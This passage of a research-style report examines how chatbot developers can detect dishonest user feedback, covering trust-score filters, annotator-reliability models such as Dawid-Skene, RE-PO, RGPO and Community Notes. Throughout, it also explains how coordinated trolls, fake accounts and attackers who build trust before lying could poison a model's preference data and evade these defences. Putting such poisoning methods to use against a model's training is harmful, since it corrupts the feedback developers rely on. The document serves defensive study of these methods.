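Without a trusted anchor, the filter has to check labels against other labels. Ju and colleagues split the training messages into three parts, trained a classifier on two of them, and used it to predict the labels in the third. They repeated this until every message had a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on its label. Holding the label back matters because a classifier can memorise a false label and then predict it.

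A natural trust score is the probability that the held-out classifier gives to the user's label. If the classifier assigns a 60% probability to a message being unsafe and the user marked it safe, the trust score is 0.4.

Three methods deal with doubtful labels without using information about who gave them. The simplest, per-example removal, discards every label whose trust score falls below a threshold. The second flips those labels instead. The third, soft bootstrapping, keeps all the examples but trains the classifier towards a blend of the user's label and the classifier's current prediction.

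After cleaning the training labels, the researchers trained a new classifier on the remaining data. They used it to clean the validation set, the separate examples that help decide when to stop training, because trolls had labelled some of those too. They then trained the final classifier on the cleaned data.

Trolls help train the classifier that checks their labels, which is its weak point. The classifier can catch false labels only if the true ones form a clearer pattern. It may therefore miss a lie that many users repeat, because the repetition forms a pattern, which random errors usually don't.

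### Using the author's other labels

Per-user removal counts how often the held-out classifier disagrees with each user and discards everything from users above a threshold. Several labels from the same user give stronger evidence than one. Suppose the classifier is right 70% of the time, helpers always label correctly, and trolls always lie. The classifier would then disagree with 30% of helpers' labels, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that a user is a troll. But if the classifier's mistakes are independent and each user gives ten labels, it would disagree with six or more of them for only about 5% of helpers and about 85% of trolls.

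Removing whole users is also crude. A careless helper loses nine good labels along with the bad one, and a troll who stays under the threshold keeps every lie. Ju and colleagues therefore tried removing both suspicious users and suspicious individual labels. They also tried a softer version, called soft PURR (per-user robust removal), which gives each label a score that depends partly on its own trust and partly on its author's record:

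score = (1 − α) · T + α · A

T is the trust score of the label, A is the average trust of the user's other labels, and α sets how much the user's record counts. The paper's formula and its text disagree on which value of α gives the per-example method. This report uses α = 0, which matches the shorter description by Shuster and colleagues. Anyone copying a setting from the paper should check which convention it follows, because under the opposite one α = 0.2 would give most of the weight to the user's record.

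Suppose a doubtful label has a trust of 0.4, and α and the threshold for keeping a label are both 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and the filter keeps the label. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.35, and the filter discards it. Per-example removal with the same threshold would discard the label in both cases.

Shuster and colleagues describe a version of the score that adds the label's own trust to α times the sum of the user's other scores. With about ten labels per user, a sum and an average rank users in nearly the same order, but on a public chatbot they might not. A developer who used the sum would reward people for submitting many labels. With α at 0.5, a label with a trust of 0.4 would score 4.45 if the user's other labels were nine averaging 0.9, and 15.25 if they were ninety-nine averaging 0.3.

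### Results against ordinary trolls

Shuster and colleagues give the error rates of the final classifiers.

| Method | Error with helpers only | Error with half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% |
| Standard training, no filter | 4% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
| Flipping doubtful labels | 6% | 23% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% |
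| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% |
| Per-user and per-example removal | 5% | 12% |

The combined method cut the error from 31% to 12%, about four-fifths of the way to the 8% of perfect removal, which uses the researchers' knowledge of who the trolls are. Perfect removal still leaves twice as many errors as training on helpers alone, presumably because it leaves only half as many examples.

In the table, the user's record helped when the filter also used the individual label, but per-user removal by itself did worse than per-example removal. That may be because the data had only ten honest users, so wrongly removing one throws away a tenth of the honest labels. These results support a narrower claim than Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best.

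Filtering can also do harm when nobody is attacking. When every user was a helper, per-user removal raised the error from 4% to 6%, while soft PURR left it unchanged. With about twenty users, though, a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also measured precision, the share of discarded examples that were truly bad. For standard trolls it was roughly 52% to 67%, depending on the method. The baseline for comparison is the precision of removing examples at random. If trolls supplied half the examples and falsified all of them, that baseline would be 50%, and a filter with 52% precision would barely improve on it. If they falsified 80% of their labels, the baseline would be 40%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because if exactly half of all labels had been flipped, the true and false ones would have cancelled out, and standard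 training could hardly have reached an error as low as 31%.

A filter with poor precision can still improve the data. Suppose 80 of the 200 labels are false, and the filter discards 80 labels with a precision of 60%. It removes 48 false labels and 32 true ones. The remaining 120 contain 32 false labels, so the false share falls from 40% to 27%. That helps the classifier, but the filter has also removed more than a quarter of the true labels. If the developer also used the discarded labels to decide whom to ban, many of the people it banned could be helpers.

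### Trolls that the filter trusted

The filters failed against gaslight trolls, who submit only subtle unsafe messages and mark all of them safe. No filter improved on the 21% error of standard training, and most had errors between 28% and 38%.

Helpers submit only ordinary messages, so no honest label contradicts the trolls' false labels on subtle ones. Those false labels are therefore the clearest pattern in this part of the data. A held-out classifier trained on some gaslight trolls' labels learns to treat subtle abuse as safe, so it agrees with the same false labels when it checks them. It might well have agreed without that training, because crowdworkers wrote many of these messages to fool a classifier.

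The filter also has to discard some labels, and the ones it now flags are often honest. Suppose helpers supply 50 safe and 50 unsafe messages, all correctly labelled, and gaslight trolls add 100 unsafe messages marked safe. The classifier is trained on 150 "safe" labels and 50 "unsafe" ones, so it is biased towards "safe" and its predictions are most likely to conflict with the labels of helpers who report abuse. Every honest "unsafe" label that the filter removes makes the next classifier more permissive.

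Averaging trust scores over a user's record makes this worse. If the classifier gives every label from a gaslight troll a trust score of 0.8, the troll averages 0.8. A helper whose labels score 0.9 on five harmless messages and 0.4 on five abusive ones averages 0.65, so the filter would rate the troll as more trustworthy than the helper.

Unfiltered training had a lower error rate against gaslight trolls (21%) than against standard trolls (31%), probably because gaslight trolls never mislabel ordinary messages, so helpers could still teach the classifier about plain insults.

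The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* is similar. The attacker votes consistently for a false claim about a subject that hardly anyone else rates, so there are few other votes to check theirs against. Hillel and colleagues call for defences against "malicious but protocol-compliant user feedback", but nobody appears to have tried the SafetyMix filters on this attack. It would help against a lone attacker if the developer put all of a user's votes in the same part of the data, so that the classifier checking them had not been trained on any of them. Otherwise the classifier would learn from some of the attacker's votes and be more likely to accept the rest. An attacker with several accounts could get around this by spreading the votes among them.

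Trusted labels would help more. If experts correctly labelled even a few dozen subtle messages, the classifier would have some evidence against the gaslight trolls. But the developer would have to know which kind of message to send to the experts, and could not learn this from the automatic scores.

### Real messages and real votes

Ju and colleagues also tested the methods on 527 real utterances from BlenderBot 3's deployment, and user-based methods again did best. This test measured how well the methods judged message quality, but did not examine whether users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes were honest.

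One assumption behind user-based scoring is that a person's past messages help to predict future ones. Shuster and colleagues found support for this in the same deployment, where people who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. But the evidence from BlenderBot 3 suggests that many rude users did not vote dishonestly.

When Xu and colleagues later applied the approach to 94,428 real votes, agreement with crowdworkers rose by only 1.3 points. Shuster and colleagues had written that filtering might give much better statistics if hostile users explained the disagreements between voters and crowdworkers. One possible reason for the small gain is that real voters were probably far less hostile than a population in which half are trolls. Another is that Xu and colleagues used plain per-user removal, which had done worse on SafetyMix than soft PURR or the combined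 method.

A third reason is that the filter had few votes from each user. Only 19% of the analysed conversations contained a vote, and those averaged between two and three votes each. Some people must have returned for more conversations, but many would have left fewer than the ten labels that SafetyMix gives each user. For someone with a single vote, user-level scoring is the same as example-level scoring.

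Cleaning the votes also did almost nothing to improve judgments of safety. The reward model trained only on votes was right about whether a message was safe 79.4% of the time before cleaning and 79.7% after. A model trained only on data from crowdworkers scored 90.4%. Adding the cleaned votes lowered this to 87.6% but slightly improved the model's general judgment of good and bad answers, so a developer who looked only at the general score would have missed the loss in safety accuracy.

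### Scores for annotators, voters and software agents

Newer studies let the trust score and the model improve together. In *RE-PO* (2025), each annotator has an estimated reliability η, the chance that the person labels a pair of answers correctly. Let p be the probability, according to the model in training, that the answer the annotator chose is the better one. Bayes' rule then gives a weight for the label:

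w = η · p / [ η · p + (1 − η) · (1 − p) ]

Early in training, the model gives an annotator's choice a probability p near 0.5, so the weight w is close to the annotator's reliability η. Later, the model's predictions affect the weight more. If p is only 0.05, w falls to about 0.17 for an annotator with a reliability of 0.8, but only to 0.5 for one with a reliability of 0.95. Updating the reliabilities from the weights and repeating the process should gradually separate good annotators from bad ones.

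*RE-PO* includes a proof that these estimates converge on each annotator's true reliability from any starting point between 0 and 1. The proof makes idealised assumptions and applies to averages over a population of labels. A real model that has already learned a false claim will assign a high p to the labels that taught it the claim, and so raise the estimated reliability of the annotators who gave them.

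*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses reliability scores to shrink or enlarge each label's effect on the model's weights, a form of down-weighting. The method improved the trained models in tests on two collections of ratings, but only one collection identified its annotators. For the other, the researchers used each annotation's position in a list as a stand-in for a person, which they concede may add noise. A company that separates votes from user accounts would face the same difficulty.

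Both methods score recruited annotators, and even in that group, removing the unreliable ones can change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators tended to see less harm, so removing them shifted the average judgment toward harmful. Demographic traits, politics and psychology barely predicted which annotators were inconsistent.

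Among the public, voters on model rankings have received the most scrutiny. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the ranking site, compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. Suppose model B has won 200 of 999 past comparisons with model A, and a win for B counts as the higher rating. A new vote for B gets the value p = (200 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.201. The test adds up the logarithms of a user's values, as does a test that other researchers later proposed for the site, and flags the user if the total is too extreme for the number of votes. With an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, a user who always voted for B in comparisons like this one would first cross the threshold at the twentieth vote. The site checks at five random points in a user's first hundred votes so that people can't plan around the checks. *Chatbot Arena* calls the procedure heuristic and reports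 that it seemed to work well in small tests. *SciArena* (2025), a ranking of models that answer scientific questions, adopted the same test.

Trust scoring now extends to software agents that write to a shared memory. In *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), each stored tip has a score from 0 to 10, with up to 6 points coming from votes by agents and people. The system treats a new tip as if it already had ten votes from agents and three from people, evenly split. This limits the effect of a few early votes, so three real upvotes from agents and one from a person lift a typical new tip only from 7.0 to 7.71. Each identity gets one vote per tip, but the system does not score the voters, so the design does not protect against many false accounts. By the same formula, 90 agents and 27 people acting together would lift the tip to 9.7.

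Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside personal preferences such as "Make it shorter" when filtering complaints from real chatbot users, but they did not score the users. No company appears to have published a test of trust scores for users who vote on a commercial chatbot's answers. Some chatbot companies may use such scores privately, since banks and online shops have scored accounts for fraud for years, but outsiders cannot tell how often the chatbot companies' scores are wrong.

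### Earning trust before abusing it

A score that depends on past behaviour gives an attacker a reason to behave well for a while. With the soft score from the worked example, where α and the threshold are both 0.5, a user whose other labels average 0.9 can pass any label with a trust above 0.1, while a user whose other labels average 0.5 needs a trust above 0.5. Someone who votes honestly on easy questions for a month could then pass votes that would be rejected as too doubtful from a newcomer.

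Researchers in other fields have long known that people can game trust scores. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a "camouflage attack", in which reviewers give fair ratings until a shop trusts them and then start to lie. Trust models that assume stable behaviour may be vulnerable to it. An attacker with a ruined reputation can also open a new account, which starts with a neutral trust score of 0.5 in the systems that study examined. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) adds the "on-off attack", in which someone alternates good and bad behaviour so that the system mistakes each bad act for an occasional error.

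An attacker can also vote honestly on most subjects and falsely on a chosen one. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) studied methods that trust workers whose answers usually stay close to the majority's. It calculated which answers from malicious workers would cause the largest possible errors on selected items, and found the methods vulnerable. Someone attacking a chatbot could similarly vote honestly on recipes and essays but dishonestly on one brand of phone.

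One published trust rule shows how a long record can protect an attacker. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) scores agents that write to a shared memory. Each starts with a trust of 1 and loses the right to write below 0.3. A good or bad act changes the score by

δ / (1 + 0.01 · n)

where n is the number of acts the system has already recorded for that agent. A verified good memory has a δ of +0.015, and flagged content has a δ of −0.03. The designers made penalties larger than rewards so that trust would be harder to gain than to lose.

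However, the divisor shrinks penalties as well as rewards. A new agent that submitted only flagged content would lose its access after 27 items, while an agent with 1,000 past acts and a score still at 1 could submit about 290. An agent that submitted two verified memories for every flagged item might never lose access, because the verified memories would roughly offset the penalty.

A developer can give a user's recent behaviour more weight so that the score reflects changes sooner. But a score based on someone's last five votes is much noisier than one based on their last hundred, and it lets attackers rebuild a reputation quickly. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated suppliers of computer chips that behaved well for 500,000 transactions and then produced more defects for the next 500,000. The reputation system eventually adapted, but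 it received a report of each defect. A chatbot's developer usually has no equivalent, and may never discover that a vote on a matter of opinion was false.

SafetyMix does not cover attackers who earn trust. Its trolls follow the same rule from their first label to their last. A troll with N set to 50% mixes true and false labels and would be harder to catch, because under the earlier assumptions the classifier would disagree with at least six of the troll's ten labels only 38% of the time. But that troll lies at random, while a deliberate attacker would lie only about the subject that mattered to them.

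No published experiment seems to have tested an attacker who votes honestly for weeks on a chatbot that trains on its users' votes, gains a high trust score and then exploits it. The closest tests used simulated attackers on Chatbot Arena who cast ordinary votes as cover. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, attackers whose cover votes followed the public ranking easily avoided detection. But those attackers wanted to move a ranking, and they mixed in the cover votes throughout instead of building a reputation first.

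## Comparing users who rate the same output

In SafetyMix, each message has only one label. If several users rate the same message, a developer can compare the users with one another instead of relying on a classifier that trolls helped to train. Even a user who lies can be useful if the lies are consistent enough.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to know how often each person who takes a patient's history gets something wrong, when nobody knows the true answer. They could have counted each person's mistakes if they had the correct answers, or worked out the most likely answers if they had the error rates. They had neither, so they guessed one, used it to estimate the other, and kept alternating between the two.

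When users mark messages safe or unsafe, the initial estimate of the probability that a message is unsafe might be the share of users who marked it unsafe. The method then uses these probabilities to estimate how often each user marks unsafe messages safe and how often they mark safe messages unsafe. Suppose a user rated three messages with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being unsafe, and marked the first and third safe. Together the three count as 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8 unsafe messages, of which the user marked 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 safe. The user's estimated error rate on unsafe messages is therefore 1.0 / 1.8, or about 56%.

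The next step uses the error rates to recalculate the probability q that each message is unsafe:

q = π · U / [π · U + (1 − π) · S]

Here π is the estimated share of all messages that are unsafe. U is the probability of the message's votes if it is unsafe, found by multiplying the probabilities of the individual votes. S is the same probability if the message is safe. The procedure then recalculates the error rates from the new values of q, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene call this procedure, known as expectation-maximization (EM), "slow but sure".

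*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. A majority vote would pick category 1. But the third annotator is the most accurate, and category 2 is four times as common as category 1, so the formula gives category 1 a probability of 0.11. Even if the two categories were equally common, the probability would be 0.34.

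The same arithmetic removes the influence of people who pay no attention. If an annotator answers "category 1" 90% of the time regardless of the true category, their vote multiplies U and S by the same number and cancels out. An annotator who is consistently too strict still provides information, because the method estimates how much to discount that person's complaints.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given correct label, users make mistakes independently. A coordinated campaign breaks this assumption. If one person's 300 false accounts all press thumbs up under the same answer, the formula counts them as 300 independent ratings, and the combined probability that the answer is good comes close to 1 even if the formula gives each account only a little trust.

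### Turning trolls' votes into evidence

Suppose five users rate the same messages. Two are helpers who are right 95% of the time, and three are trolls who are wrong 95% of the time. When a message is unsafe, the most likely result is two votes for "unsafe" and three for "safe", so the majority is wrong. Majority vote would give the correct label only about 13% of the time.

A developer who knew the error rates could label messages far more accurately by reversing the trolls' votes. If safe and unsafe messages were equally common, the helpers' two votes for "unsafe" would alone put the odds that the message is unsafe at 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. Each troll's vote for "safe" is also 19 times as likely if the message is unsafe, because the trolls nearly always lie. All five votes together raise the odds to about 2.5 million to 1. With this method, 99.9% of labels are correct, compared with 95%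 for a single helper.

Discarding or down-weighting the trolls' votes would waste this information. Passonneau and Carpenter likewise note that, with two possible labels, a perfect liar is as informative as a perfectly honest person. They add that if too many annotators are adversarial, the Dawid and Skene model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". They had seen no sign of adversarial labelling in any dataset they collected.

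### Two readings of the same votes

The developer in the example knew who the trolls were. The votes alone cannot provide that knowledge, however many there are.

Suppose that 10% of the messages are unsafe, and that two of the five users are helpers and three are trolls. Every possible pattern of five votes would be just as likely if 90% of the messages were unsafe and the helpers and trolls switched roles, because swapping the labels "safe" and "unsafe" cancels out the change in roles. The votes therefore show that two groups contradict each other, but not which group is lying.

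An algorithm still has to choose one reading, and its starting guess usually determines which. If it starts from the majority vote, the three trolls look reliable in the first round and the two helpers look like liars, and each later round reinforces this. The final labels would be wrong 99.9% of the time, more often than the simple majority vote, and the method would assign them very high confidence.

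Adding an assumption can remove the symmetry. In *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) show the symmetry for a single assessor who sorts cases into categories. They remove it by constraining the error rates, for example by assuming that the assessor is more likely to give the correct diagnosis than any particular wrong one. That assumption is sensible for doctors, but a developer who made it about every user would be ruling out consistent trolls.

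Developers could instead assume that helpers outnumber trolls, which is probably true of most public chatbots most of the time. But campaigns create false accounts to outnumber helpers, and they need a majority only among the people who rate the answers they target.

### A test with synthetic trolls

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, instead assumed that most of the messages were safe, reasoning that any decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. His method, latent class analysis, is close to Dawid and Skene's. It sorts the messages into two unlabelled groups and estimates how often each user marks the messages in each group safe. Ilagan then labelled the larger group "safe". The idea came from automated essay marking, where researchers correct for strict and lenient human markers before training a program on their marks.

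He used 200 real messages from the same source as SafetyMix and created 50 synthetic users. For each message, he picked five users at random to rate it, so each user rated about 20. Between 10% and 30% of the messages were unsafe. Helpers made mistakes 5% of the time. Trolls made up 50% or 90% of the users and corrupted 80% or 95% of their labels. "Diligent" trolls corrupted a label by reversing it, while "lazy" ones chose a label at random.

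With 90% trolls, all five raters of a message would be trolls in about 58% of cases. An analysis can recover the correct labels for those messages only by reversing the trolls' votes. Latent class analysis did this very accurately, and always beat majority vote, when the trolls were diligent and deliberately gave the wrong answer for 95% of their labels. It was highly inaccurate, and sometimes did worse than majority vote, when the same number of trolls were lazy and corrupted labels by answering at random. A lazy troll who corrupts 95% of labels is still right 52.5% of the time by chance, so reversing those votes doesn't help.

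The method is therefore strongest against the attack that defeats filters based on agreement, in which many accounts submit the same false ratings. It also takes little compute, because it uses only the table of votes, not the text. Ilagan measured the accuracy of the recovered labels in 500 runs of each scenario. He could do only five runs of the fuller test, in which he also trained a safety classifier on those labels, but the pattern was similar.

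Ilagan did not have the computing resources to compare his method with the SafetyMix filters. He argues that they would have failed in the same cases as majority vote, since both rely on the consensus. This is plausible but untested. The comparison would also need to account for how many ratings each method uses. His method used 1,000 ratings for 200 messages, while the SafetyMix filters use one label per message.

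The trolls were also easier to model than some real ones would be, because each applied a single habit to every message. The method cannot fit a user who gives only one kind of label, and Ilagan suggests removing such users from the table. That would exclude the SafetyMix troll who marks everything safe, but also some honest people. If 10% of messages are unsafe, about one helper in twenty would happen to mark all 20 of their messages safe.

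Attackers may be able to break the assumption that most messages are safe. If the messages come from users, as they do in SafetyMix, a campaign could submit enough subtle abuse to make unsafe messages the majority. The method would then swap the two classes and misread every user. Ilagan notes that even without an attack, the assumption could fail in a small batch of new data.

### Reversing votes during preference tuning

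Newer methods estimate reliability while training the model. Three of them can treat a label that is probably wrong as evidence for the opposite label.

| Source | What it estimates | What it does with the estimate | Who gave the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | A trust value from −1 to 1 for each rater | Shrinks the effect of a vote, or reverses it | Simulated experts, some adversarial |
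| *RE-PO* | The chance that each label is correct | Trains towards the opposite answer if the label is probably wrong | Recruited annotators, and simulated random errors |
| *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* | A table of error rates for each annotator | Infers the better answer, then gives disputed pairs less weight | Recruited annotators |

The most direct treatment of hostile raters is by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They train a reward model on comparisons between two attempts at a task, and give each expert k a trust value α. The probability that the expert prefers the first attempt is

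σ( α · [ R₁ − R₂ ] )

where R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's scores for the two attempts and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. If α is 1, a vote for the first attempt raises its score. If α is 0, the vote has no effect, and if α is −1, it raises the score of the other attempt. The experts do not have to rate the same pairs, because all their votes train the same reward model.

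The same symmetry appears here, since reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But a robot trained on the reversed scores would do the task as badly as it could. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores equal and every expert equally trusted, so the larger group of experts determines the direction of the first step. The method found the correct direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one liar, but in none with one reliable expert and three liars.

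The reward model's initial scores mattered almost as much as the numbers of experts. When the model started with large random scores, the method found the correct direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one liar. Those initial scores agreed with some experts by chance, and training locked in that agreement.

When the direction was correct, reversing votes helped a lot. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four experts always lied. The arm succeeded about 85% of the time, while an arm trained by the same basic method without trust values almost never did. Robots trained on very little feedback tended to do better when the experts included a consistent liar than when they included another expert who voted at random.

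These liars were as simple as Ilagan's diligent trolls. When Hosseini and colleagues made one expert lie only a quarter or half of the time, the expert's trust value settled near zero or slightly above, so the method largely ignored that expert's votes instead of reversing them. The method gives each expert a single trust value across all subjects, so an attacker who lied on only one subject would get a positive value, and the method would count the lies as sincere.

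*RE-PO* applies a similar idea to chatbots, using its estimate w of the chance that a label is correct. Training pushes the model's probability for the chosen answer towards w, so it strengthens the annotator's choice if w is 0.9 but favours the rejected answer if w is 0.1. A sincere person with rare tastes could therefore fare worse than under a filter that deletes suspect votes, because their votes would train the model to do the opposite of what they want.

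The tests used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. The largest gain was 7.0 percentage points in the length-adjusted win rate. But the data for that experiment did not identify the annotators, so the researchers treated them all as one person, and the result is not evidence about comparing users. The gain also fell to between 2.4 and 2.9 points when they changed the starting value for reliability from 0.9 to any of the three other values they tried.

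A better test of per-user scores used MultiPref, a collection of preferences from 227 identified annotators. On this data, the method raised the adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. The researchers also added random errors to copies of another dataset, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. Neither experiment included people or programs that coordinated to give false ratings.

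RGPO, the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, is the closest to Dawid and Skene's. Annotators rate the same pairs of answers, and the method gives each annotator a 3×3 table of probabilities, because they can prefer either answer or call a tie. It uses these tables to infer the better answer, so it can treat a consistent liar's vote as evidence for the opposite answer. It then reduces each table to one reliability score, the annotator's average chance of giving the correct label.

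The second stage measures how far the annotators agree, giving more say to those with higher scores. If P is the weighted share who prefer the first answer, the agreement s and the training weight are

s = 1 + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂ (1 − P)

weight = ½ · [ tanh(s / λ) + 1 ]

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and rises towards 1, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises. If λ is 1 and five equally reliable people rate a pair, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51, so a disputed pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

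The method has a larger effect at an earlier step, where it drops every pair it classifies as a tie. On MultiPref, it classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. Dropping ties may protect the model from noise, but it also removes many of the comparisons on which honest people disagree. A campaign that voted against a popular answer could perhaps turn the comparison into a tie, which the method would then drop.

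RGPO usually improved the results. With direct preference optimization on MultiPref, it raised a Llama model's adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. But on Arena-Hard, a test made from difficult user requests, a Qwen model's score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The average reliability score on MultiPref was 0.65, and a few annotators scored below 0.4. Most of these low scores belonged to people who had labelled very few examples. Most users of a public chatbot also vote rarely, so a developer who acted on such scores might penalise newcomers for having no record.

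### What a small trusted set buys

Labels from a trusted expert can replace the assumption about who is in the majority. In the example with two helpers and three trolls, the two readings disagree about almost every message. If an expert is right 95% of the time, one label on a disputed message would favour the true reading by about 19 to 1, and three that agreed would favour it by almost 7,000 to 1. Choosing between two readings of the same votes therefore takes only a few labels, whereas Meta bought thousands to train a reward model.

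Real feedback may have more than two plausible readings. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study learning when only a fraction α of the data is trustworthy and an adversary controls the rest. They let the algorithm return a short list of answers, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) traces this idea to error-correcting codes, where a message can arrive so garbled that the receiver can only list the possible originals.

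Suppose a developer asks users how long answers should be. The honest 40% answer about 200 words, and a campaign that controls the other 60% answers 500. The overall average, 380, suits neither group. A list-making algorithm would find both groups and return 200 and 500. The campaign could hide among the honest users by giving numbers close to 200, but then it would hardly change the result. Charikar and colleagues prove that this reasoning holds for a broad class of problems, including ones with many dimensions, where the groups are much harder to see.

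The guarantee weakens as honest users become rarer. The possible error in estimating an average grows roughly as 1/√α, where α is the honest share, so it doubles when α falls from 40% to 10%. The list may also get longer, because more groups are large enough to be the honest one.

A small set of verified examples can then identify the right answer in the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from two candidates to sixteen would multiply the number by about four. The verified examples have to come from the same population as the honest data, though, so a hundred checked recipes would not show which users to believe about medicine.

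Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply the same idea to people who rate items. They first explain why the organiser must rate some items too. If honest raters are a minority, an adversary can create a second group that copies their behaviour but shuffles the items. The impostors agree with one another as often as the honest raters do, make as many mistakes and are as generous, so the organiser needs an outside judgment to tell the two groups apart.

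The algorithm looks for large groups of users with similar opinions about which items are best. If at least 20% of users are honest, there can be no more than five separate groups of that size, and the organiser can check each against a few ratings of their own. Because any two users have probably rated few or none of the same items, the algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for a simple pattern across the whole table, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like.

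The number of ratings each person must give does not grow with the number of users. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each user must give 1 / (β · α³ · ε⁴) ratings and the organiser 1 / (β · ε²), where α is the honest share of users, β is the share of items the organiser wants to select as the best, and ε is the acceptable loss of quality. Halving the honest share multiplies each user's work by eight but barely changes the organiser's. Halving the acceptable loss multiplies each user's work by sixteen and the organiser's by four. Because the formulas omit the constants, they cannot be used to estimate whether a real system would need fifty ratings from each user or fifty thousand.

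The organiser chooses and rates items after everyone else has finished, so attackers cannot know which items will be checked and rate only those honestly. The same precaution would be useful to a chatbot's developer. The other conditions are harder to meet. Users have to rate items assigned at random, but people normally rate whatever they were reading. Honest users also have to make independent errors, which they may not do if they have all read the same misleading news story.

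The theorem guarantees a selection of items that the organiser would rate highly. On matters of taste, several groups may be sincere, but the organiser's few ratings decide which group's preference counts as the truth.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add explanations to misleading posts, works without an answer key. Users propose notes and other users rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if it does well with raters who usually disagree with each other. The core of the system predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

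predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The number μ is the overall average, iᵤ is higher for users who rate generously, and iₙ is higher for notes that people like regardless of their views. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive if both lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite ways. The system infers these viewpoints from past ratings alone, by finding the division that best explains them. That division is often political.

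X judges a note mainly by iₙ, the part of its appeal that viewpoint does not explain. The fitting procedure penalises a large iₙ more than a large fₙ, so it attributes a note's support to shared views where possible.

Suppose that μ is 0.5, users are equally generous, and there are two camps with fᵤ = 1 and fᵤ = −1. All 900 raters from the first camp call note A helpful, and all 100 from the second call it unhelpful. Note A has 90% approval, but viewpoint explains everything, with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0. Note B has only 80% approval, spread evenly over both camps, so its fₙ is 0 and its iₙ is 0.3. Note B wins, and another thousand supporters of note A from the first camp would make no difference. (The penalties would shrink all these numbers a little.)

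This protects well against a campaign whose accounts all behave alike. But a more patient campaign could open 100 accounts that rate like the second camp for a while and then have them all call note A helpful. Approval in the second camp would rise from 0 to 50%, and iₙ from 0 to about 0.25. False accounts could also lower the score of a good note. If enough of them joined the first camp to halve its approval of note B, iₙ would fall from 0.3 to about 0.1.

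X has published its code and ratings, so outsiders can check the scores, but attackers can also work out which camp each of their accounts belongs to. Making an account appear to hold a false viewpoint still takes time and requires many ratings that the attacker may not want to give.

A large group of consistent trolls would cause a different problem, because no note could succeed without some of their votes. If helpers approve of every good note and trolls approve of every bad one, the main division in the ratings is between helpers and trolls. The system would treat them as camps with opposing views, and iₙ would be 0 for good and bad notes alike. The formula has no trusted reference point, so it treats a dishonest camp the same way as a sincere one.

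A chatbot developer could use this kind of score to reward answers that please people with opposing tastes. It would suit political questions better than requests for a certain style, because an answer that only one group likes would score low, even if it was exactly what a member of that group had asked for.

### Most answers have one reader

Community Notes can compare raters because thousands of people read the same note. A chatbot writes a new answer for each request, and usually only the person who asked reads it. Dawid and Skene's method needs ratings of the same answer from different users, but most chatbot answers would have only one rating.

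Showing each answer to more people would take a lot of effort. Users of BlenderBot 3 voted on about 4.5% of its messages. At that rate, a developer who relied on voluntary votes would have to show an answer to about 110 people to collect five votes. Asking users directly would get more votes from each person, but turn them into unpaid annotators. Ilagan also found that his method got worse when he spread the same number of ratings per message over more users. The method needs at least twice as many messages as users, so a chatbot with a million voters would need at least two million shared messages.

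Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Ilagan warns that people may object if strangers check ratings of their conversations. Removing the user's name would not help someone who had described an illness or pasted in a contract. The comparison is also impossible if the developer doesn't record which votes came from the same person.

Strangers would also be judging something slightly different from what the user judged. A programmer who presses thumbs down because the code failed when it ran knows more than five strangers who only read it. If all five strangers find the code convincing, the method would count the programmer's rating as an error.

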